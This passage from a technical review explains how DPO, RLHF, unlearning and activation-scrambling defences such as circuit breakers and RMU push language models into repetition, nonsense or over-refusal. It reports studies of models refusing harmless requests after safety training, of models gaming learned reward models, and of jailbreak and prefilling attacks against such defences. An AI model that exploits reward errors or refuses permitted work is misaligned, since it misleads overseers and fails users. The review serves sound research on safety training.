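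Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, using Pythia-410M, a small older model, and the Anthropic-HH set of human preferences. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. With their β of 0.1, these changes reduce a pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.21. The lower loss suggests that training went well, but a fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated text, some of it deliberately scrambled, fell by 27.55, more than that of the rejected answers.

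Ren and Sutherland had earlier studied where the probability goes. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and for 500 of the prompts they tracked the two answers, rephrasings of both, unrelated sentences and random words. In their main DPO experiment, every kind of text they tracked became less likely. For each preferred answer, they also added up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model ranked first at each position. That total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred answers had raised the log-probability of those answers more slowly, from −130 to −90.

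The longer the researchers trained a model on preferred answers before starting DPO, the faster the probability of the tracked answers fell once DPO began, which also fits the derivation. Longer training makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely, and both strengthen squeezing. Preference data often come from people or other models, so many rejected answers are ones the trained model would hardly ever write.

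DPO's push weakens as training proceeds, because its gradient carries the factor βσ(−β(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)), which shrinks as the margin grows, much as NPO's weight does. But the factor compares the model with its reference, so DPO at first pushes at full strength even on an answer that was already very unlikely before training. The factor also shrinks slowly. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, its average fell by only 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples.

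### When the two answers are alike

If the preferred and rejected answers differ in a single token after the same text, the softmax terms in their gradients cancel. A step then raises the preferred token's score, lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. By this simple derivation, the preferred token should always gain probability. Squeezing can begin only after the answers diverge, when the upward and downward pushes apply after different preceding text.

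Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when each answer is a single token. They trained each model on a single prompt and repeated the experiment for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained probability.

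Their explanation brings in a part of the network that the simple derivation leaves out. A token's score is the inner product of the model's hidden state, a vector summarising the text so far, with a vector *W* belonging to the token. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along *W*_No − *W*_Never, which changes the score of any token *k* in proportion to

*W*_k · (*W*_No − *W*_Never)

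Suppose each vector were a single number, 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference *W*_No − *W*_Never is then +1, and the scores change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The score for "No" has risen relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but the score for "Yes" has risen relative to both. Real vectors have many more coordinates, and training also adjusts the vectors themselves, which helps "No".

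Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. Because the models already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a separate scoring model chose between them. After DPO, the models complied with requests they had previously refused, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

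The result shows that probability lost by the preferred answers can also move to coherent but harmful text, such as compliance with an unsafe request, which is not degenerate collapse. It also weakens the common advice that developers can avoid the problem by letting the model write its own training answers. Such answers start out fairly likely, which should limit squeezing, but similar refusals still lowered each other's probability.

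### Choosing the data and training on both answers

For this second problem, Razin and colleagues removed pairs whose answers look alike to the model. They add up the model's hidden states over the preferred answer to get *H*⁺ and over the rejected answer to get *H*⁻, and compute

*H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖²

A high value predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. In tests, the ranking matched how much probability the answer lost, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values, after a correction for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Adding the ordinary prediction loss on preferred answers also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. The filter has to discard at least 85% of the pairs, because refusals dropped again when more than 15% were kept.

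To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough that the later penalty no longer falls on a near-zero probability. They tested the method on Qwen1.5-1.8B, using two other language models to compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model that had first trained only on preferred answers.

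| Passes of DPO | Wins according to GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wins according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The comparison excluded degenerate answers, so the table shows that ordinary answers improved but not whether fewer answers collapsed. Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the remedy on Pythia-410M. Preferred answers fell by 12.2, slightly more than the 11.9 under plain DPO, though unrelated text fell by only 20.3 instead of 27.6.

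### Shrinking the push on unlikely answers

Developers could avoid squeezing by not penalising rejected answers at all, but *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the penalty may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than supervised training. Mouiche and Bahi therefore keep the penalty and weaken it for answers that have become unlikely. They multiply *r*⁻ in the DPO loss by a gate

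*g* = σ(α(*s* − τ))

where *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities, α is 50 and τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when *s* is 0.2, 0.5 when *s* is 0.1 and 0.08 when *s* is 0.05. It never drops below 0.007, so some of the penalty always remains. A second version sets *s* to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005, which keeps the gate above 0.43.

| Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated text |
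|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after training on both answers | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |
| Cal-DPO, no gate | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

The entries are changes in log-probability. Part of the gain is a side effect of the gate: the gated margin grows more slowly, so DPO scales down its updates later and keeps pushing the preferred answer's probability up for longer. The probability of preferred answers rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Cal-DPO, an earlier method without a gate, does nearly as well on this model by pulling each answer's log-probability towards a fixed distance from its value under the reference model.

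The size of the improvement is uncertain. Mouiche and Bahi report DPO's effect on preferred answers as −11.9 in their main results but −4.84 in a later test of the gate's settings, on the same model and with what they describe as the same training budget. Language-model judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of pairwise comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts. The experiments measured probabilities and preferences, not repetition.

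An earlier gate gave similar results on a model that describes images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, found that plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, while their version kept it at around 50–60%. They credit the gate as the main cause of their gains, but their own tests suggest that the gentler supervised training before it contributed more to image captions. Removing that training lowered the caption score from 142.6 to 137.6, whereas replacing the adaptive gate with a constant lowered it only to 141.5.

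### Where the theory may fail

The proof of squeezing treats the input features as fixed and adjusts only the network's last layer. Fine-tuning usually changes the features too, and training on one answer alters the next-token scores after many other texts. Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training, but they checked this only in small experiments. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defends the simplified setting by arguing that several of its effects also appear in the fine-tuning of real language models.

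The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not how large it is. Under plain DPO on Anthropic-HH, preferred answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On another dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more likely.

Squeezing also explains some kinds of repetition better than others. It raises the probability of the token that was already most likely in its context, so it should first produce stock phrases and loops of ordinary English. An unrelated word can dominate the output, as in "always always always", only if training also changes the features that different texts share, which the proof assumes are fixed.

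## How optimising a learned reward leads to repetition and nonsense

Unlearning and DPO can cause collapse by making unwanted text less likely. RLHF can also cause it by making text more likely, because it trains the language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model wrongly gives a repetitive string a high score, the language model learns to write that string.

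### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, RLHF searches for the model π that maximises

*J*(π) = (average of *r*(*y*) over answers *y* from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for the answer *y*, and π₀ is the model before RLHF. The positive parameter β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a move away from π₀.

Without the KL term, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring text every time, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a better reward model or a more thorough search would not change this. Even with a perfect reward model, the optimum would be to give one excellent answer every time, and with an imperfect one that answer can be nonsense. They list earlier experiments in translation,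 summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

With the KL term, the optimum is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective gives

*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so only π\* maximises the objective.

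Suppose the original model writes a certain repetitive string with probability 0.001. The reward model gives every normal answer a score of 1 but mistakenly gives this string a 3. In the table, "true quality" is 1 for a normal answer and 0 for the string.

| β | Share of the string at the optimum | Average learned reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.008 |
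| 0.5 | 5% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 1.88 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.91 | 0.04 | 6.4 |

The change is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers at the optimum:

ln(π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂)) = ln(π₀(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₂)) + (*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/β

On this scale, the string starts with a fixed disadvantage of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 999). Its reward advantage is 2/β, which exceeds 6.9 when β is below 0.29. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

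*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the original model gives every answer some probability, the optimal fine-tuned model does too, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak because those probabilities can be tiny. In the example, normal answers keep 4% of the probability at β = 0.2 and 0.0002% at β = 0.1.

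Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the drift better than its extent. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds that the formula applies only when the objective includes the KL penalty, although training on a model's own samples tends to favour solutions close to the starting model even without the penalty.

### Learned reward rises while true quality falls

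Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how far training can safely go, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained older GPT-3 models against the small reward models, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the large one.

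The learned reward kept rising. The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, which is overoptimisation. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where the constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. By this formula the peak comes at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and the whole gain has gone once *d* is 2.7 times as large, or the KL divergence 7.4 times. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner: models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

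For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the answers move away from the texts on which it trained. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any that people preferred. Simple random noise in the reward cannot explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality, a higher learned reward still means a higher true reward on average, only by less than the score suggests.

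True reward can fall without degenerate collapse, because an overlong answer can still be fluent. The experiment also cannot capture mistakes that human raters make. The curve does, however, extend beyond reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

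The 2023 SuperHF runs suggest that the objective matters more than the training algorithm. SuperHF uses ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on it. Mukobi and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in the coefficient of the KL penalty, 0 or 0.35, and answers became very similar in the run without the penalty. The prompts included attempts to provoke harmful answers, so this evidence is directly relevant to safety training.

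Mukobi and colleagues trained a second reward model on the other half of the preference data and used it only for testing, but it also gave its highest scores to the run with near-identical answers. Two reward models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes, and scoring each answer separately cannot reveal that all the answers are alike.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more preference data can postpone the peak. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward is at most about

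σ √(2 min(*K*, ln(*pM*)))

Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), further drift cannot improve the answers but can still exploit errors in the reward model. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. In its simplest form, the formula predicts that increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the best possible gain by only about 40%.

They tested this range with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. For the smallest learned reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the tests are stronger evidence for slow growth than for an exact square root. They also selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same gain, so *K* can't be used directly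 as a safe limit for training.

### Several rounds of feedback

Developers often repeat RLHF, collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers and training a new reward model on them. This should correct the reward model errors that the language model exploited in the previous round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds on Pythia-410M with β set to 0.0001, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. The instructions were general assistant requests, so the study is evidence about preference rewards, though not about safety in particular.

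In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The best approach kept all the preference data from earlier rounds and restarted the language model from its pre-RLHF state each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

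Restarting was important. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, despite a newer reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy after prolonged training. Averaging the parameters of the old and new models improved the average result but did not fix the worst runs.

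### Limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, whether or not it has improved. If an excellent answer and a nonsense string both start with a probability of 0.001, raising either to the same higher probability adds the same penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early. At the same KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty reached the same true reward, but the penalised runs had a higher learned reward, so the gap between learned and true reward was wider. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

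A fixed KL limit also does not transfer between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports RLHF experiments in which Pythia models of three sizes, trained without a KL penalty, moved similar distances from their starting points. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse immediately, but the one with 2.8 billion severely overoptimised. A well-tuned KL penalty did keep training stable, so these limitations do not justify leaving it out.

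*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used programming tasks to test rewards computed from the model's own outputs and probabilities. With a reward based on token-level entropy, one run reached 15.8% accuracy at step 20, then collapsed into degenerate answers of about 8,174 tokens, the maximum length, and ended at 8.3%. Adding a KL penalty to this kind of reward made the collapsed answers short instead of overlong but did not improve final accuracy.

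#### Collapse onto a few patterns

The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over what the trained model writes, so it penalises text that the original model rarely wrote, but only mildly penalises dropping answers that the original model gave. Suppose the original model refuses with one particular sentence 1% of the time, and the trained model always uses that sentence. The divergence is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which is small compared with the values near 200 in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The divergence in the other order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), would be infinite, because the trained model never gives the original's other answers.

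In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a KL penalty. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems outside the training data, rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to solution patterns that worked on the training problems but did not generalise. They measured a loss of accuracy, which need not involve repetitive or nonsensical text.

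They then returned to the best checkpoint, at step 140, and continued from there with a KL penalty towards that checkpoint.

| β | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0 | fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | improved briefly at best, then fell |
| 1 | stayed stable but stopped improving |

Larger values of β greatly reduced KL(π ‖ π₀) but reduced KL(π₀ ‖ π) much less. The trained model π still wrote only the kinds of text that the checkpoint π₀ could write, but it stopped producing some of them.

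Their remedy adds one correct answer from the checkpoint to every group of answers used in training, so that the model keeps training on solutions it already had. It also replaces the model's probabilities in the training objective with a mixture of the model's and the checkpoint's. With both changes, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The researchers chose checkpoints by their score on these same problems, which inflates that figure, but accuracy on the 2025 problems also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%. Without the added answers, performance eventually collapsed again. The method requires a way to check that an answer is correct, which preference training usually lacks.

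GX-Chen and colleagues argue that neither order of the KL divergence guarantees variety. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum leaves their relative probability unchanged, so the one that starts out rarer stays rarer, however good it is. They propose adjusting the rewards so that all answers scoring above a chosen cut-off become equally likely at the optimum. This would preserve variety among good answers, but any nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores above the cut-off would become as likely as a good answer.

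#### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A model can also exploit the learned reward heavily while its KL divergence stays small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the chance that the learned reward's error on an answer exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If a model raises their frequency to 1%, these answers alone add at least 10 points to its average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Errors above a million give the same gain if they occur in just one answer out of 100,000, at a divergence of 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 from them would require a KL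 divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model may be no more useful than the original. It would answer normally almost every time, so it would not look collapsed.

The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In tests on two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two, would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. They also note that the problem can't occur if the reward has an upper limit.

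Their theory predicts that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Errors in real reward models therefore probably depend on the kind of answer, and a light tail alone does not make a reward model safe to optimise.

### When the sampled answers become identical

A model can also get stuck because it stops producing different answers to learn from. Even a correct reward can cause this. If the scores of a few possible answers are the adjustable numbers, as in the earlier softmax examples, a training step on the average reward changes the score of answer *i* by

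Δ*z*ᵢ = η *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the average reward. Take two good answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and a reward of 1 each, and a bad answer with probability 0.1 and reward 0. With η = 1, A's score rises by 0.06 and B's by only 0.03. A was already more likely than B, and the step widens its lead although the two are equally good.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the objective itself rather than to poor exploration. It argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability. In the example, this raises B's score by 0.4 and lowers A's by 0.2, and further steps make the two equally likely. The final probabilities are proportional to the rewards, so a nonsense string with a mistaken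 reward of 3 would still be three times as likely as a good answer with a reward of 1.

The loss of variety eventually removes the learning signal. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the rest:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If all the answers are the same, they all get the average reward, and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight, a model that gives one answer half the time gives that answer all eight times in 0.4% of groups. This rises to 43% of groups if the answer's probability is 0.9, and 92% if it is 0.99. The problem is worst for a model that always writes the same nonsense, because it never produces a better answer for the reward to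 reinforce.

Most of the evidence for this route comes from mathematics, coding and agent tasks with automatically checked answers. *UloRL* (2025) traces the loss of entropy to further training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts confidently. In three models, entropy fell gradually under ordinary training and rose when the researchers left those tokens out. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few processors, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed by step 30 and another failure in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

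Low entropy does not always mean poor performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy gave less varied answers and their confidence was less reliable, but the link between entropy and accuracy depended heavily on the task. Some models also improved without losing entropy. The evidence for preference rewards is more limited, and the clearest case is the model that Wolf and colleagues kept training from one round to the next.

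Rewarding entropy directly looks like an obvious remedy, but it leaves out part of what the KL penalty does:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average of ln π₀(*y*) over answers from π

The second term favours text that the original model was likely to write, which is usually sensible. An entropy bonus lacks this term, so a model can increase the bonus by writing random words. In the RLHF experiments in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, all models trained with an entropy bonus quickly overoptimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whatever the size of the bonus. Training with a KL penalty remained stable at the same learning rate.

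## Adversarial training and defences that scramble activations

DPO, RLHF and unlearning by gradient ascent all make particular texts more or less likely. Other safety methods alter the activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token and that later layers turn into next-token scores. If training moves these vectors to values that the later layers never learned to process, the model may output nonsense.

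### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations directly instead of searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into early layers *f* and later layers *g* and add a disturbance δ between them. Training then solves

minimise over the parameters: the maximum over δ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

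where *x* is the prompt, *y* the desired answer, *L* the prediction loss and ε a limit on the size of the disturbance. Each round first adjusts δ to make the good answer as unlikely as possible, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the good answer anyway.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a definite aim. Their attacker chooses δ to make a particular harmful answer *ỹ* likely:

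minimise over δ: *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*)

The defender then trains the model with the perturbation δ in place, using one loss term that makes a refusal more likely and another that makes the harmful answer less likely. In the experiments, δ was applied at four layers spread through the network, and only at the prompt positions.

The training target is a refusal, so the loss does not reward incoherent text, but the training can go wrong in other ways. If ε is large, the model may be trained against activations that no real prompt could produce. Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch to reduce this risk. The training can also cause over-refusal. In the jailbreak experiments, the right answer to every attacked prompt is a refusal, so a model can satisfy that part of the loss by refusing every prompt. Only the training on harmless conversations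 counteracts this. Sheshadri and colleagues either mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on such conversations or penalised the KL divergence from the original model on them, and found that this also stabilised training.

With the KL penalty, the side effects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were small. Compliance with harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones went from 100% to 99.8%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Attacks that write the opening of a harmful answer for the model succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 48.8%. The researchers counted a refusal only when the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, so a garbled answer would have counted as compliance. Widespread garbling is unlikely, though, because the model's score for conversation quality fell only from 0.839 to 0.829.

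### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a defence that works however the attacker phrases the request. They train on the model's activations while it processes harmful answers, and leave most of the prompts out. A frozen copy of the model supplies the original activation *h*₀(*x*), the model in training supplies *h*(*x*), and two losses compare them:

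*L*_break = max(0, cos(*h*₀(*x*), *h*(*x*))) on harmful text

*L*_keep = ‖*h*₀(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖ on benign text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training starts with all the weight on *L*_break and gradually shifts some to the other loss, until both count equally at the last step.

Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, *L*_break has a minimum, which it reaches once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. But many vectors meet this condition. In Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries, which leaves 4,095 independent directions. The loss does not set the vector's length either, and Zou and colleagues observed that the length often rises dramatically. No term in the loss specifies what the model should write next, and they describe the goal as "incoherent or refusal representations".

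Whether the model refuses or produces garbled output depends partly on the benign data. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the retain set. Leaving them out made the model somewhat harder to attack but reduced its general ability. In *X-Boundary* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues use a similar pair of losses and argue that the retained refusals draw most of the displaced activations towards ordinary refusal. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) supports this with a related method, reporting garbled output for only 3 of 320 harmful requests on Llama 3. Mistral produced garbled output more often, perhaps because it was less safe to begin with and had to be changed more.

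Circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten kinds of test, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Conversation scores hardly changed, but refusals on a sample of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

### RMU and its random target

RMU, the method that made a model write gibberish about the Challenger muscle car, sets a definite target for the activation, but the target has no meaning:

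*L* = average over hazardous text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*u‖² + α × average over benign text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here u is a random unit vector drawn before training and then kept fixed, *c* sets the target's length, and α weights the retain term.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. An early version of their unlearning method, CUT, computed the difference between a model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a topic, then pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. Later versions replaced that difference with a random vector.

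| CUT (chance on WMDP is 25%) | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why a random target leads to nonsense. Suppose RMU works perfectly. Every token of hazardous text then has the same vector, *c*u, plus a small error ε. The next-token scores are approximately

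*W*(*g*(*c*u) + *J*ε)

where *g* stands for the later layers, *J* for their sensitivity to small changes, and *W* converts the final activations into scores. The text itself has dropped out of the formula. The model must choose its next word from scores that carry almost no information about the question, and Dang and colleagues argue that it therefore loses confidence and writes wrong or meaningless answers. The formula also suggests a route to loops. If the scores are nearly the same at every position, the token that leads at one position will tend to lead at the next.

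Scrambling activations causes a different failure from gradient ascent, even when the text looks similar. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores for the first token of each answer. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO gave extreme scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens, so the entropy was very low. Models trained with RMU gave smaller, more even scores, like the original model's.

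Activations grow longer in later layers, and the loss fails to converge when they are longer than the target, whose length is *c*. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU therefore scales the target to the length of each text's original activation, using β‖*h*₀(*x*)‖u. A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it. The random vector must stay the same throughout training. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues drew a new one at each step in *Beyond forgetting* (2026), the pushes largely cancelled out. The WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas with a fixed vector it fell to 26.5%.

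### How the damage reaches harmless text

None of these losses can act on harmful text alone, because the same parameters process all text. Suppose activations have only two entries and harmful text has the vector (1, 0). Training changes a layer so that it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. This change also moves every other vector in proportion to its overlap with (1, 0).

| | Cosine with harmful text, before training | Cosine with its own original vector, after training |
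|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless text on a similar subject | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated text | 0.1 | 0.995 |

In a linear model, scrambling activations on harmful text also disrupts similar harmless text, though it barely affects unrelated text. A real network is nonlinear and can learn to separate harmful text from similar harmless text, but it needs examples of the harmless text in the retain set.

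Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their WMDP experiments, where they used general encyclopedia text as the retain set. Accuracy held up on college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones. The researchers had collected retain sets for both fields but decided against using them, because training on such similar material tended to restore what the model had just unlearned. Developers therefore have to balance protecting closely related harmless knowledge against thorough unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the random push itself, which does not target the features of an activation that carry the hazardous knowledge.

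Unlearning can also damage performance on tasks unrelated to the targeted knowledge. Dang and colleagues (2026) tested a Mistral-7B model that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security through a method that adds a random vector. When asked whether positive film reviews were positive or negative, the model gave neither answer 93.2% of the time, whereas the original model always gave one. A Mistral model unlearned in the same way and tested on negative reviews failed only 0.5% of the time. Because results vary this much, one or two harmless benchmarks cannot establish that the incoherence is confined to the targeted topics.

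### When the model refuses harmless requests

Over-refusal becomes degenerate collapse when it extends to every request. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that harmless prompts are most likely to be refused when their activations are close to the harmful region. One such prompt, from the X-Boundary experiments, is "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?"

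Lu and colleagues tested defences against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. One defence, fine-tuning on refusals to such attacks, is a simple form of adversarial training. OR-Bench and PHTest consist of harmless prompts that a cautious model may wrongly refuse.

| | Successful attacks | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on PHTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
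| Llama-3-8B, original | 58.5% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 19.5% | 22.0% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
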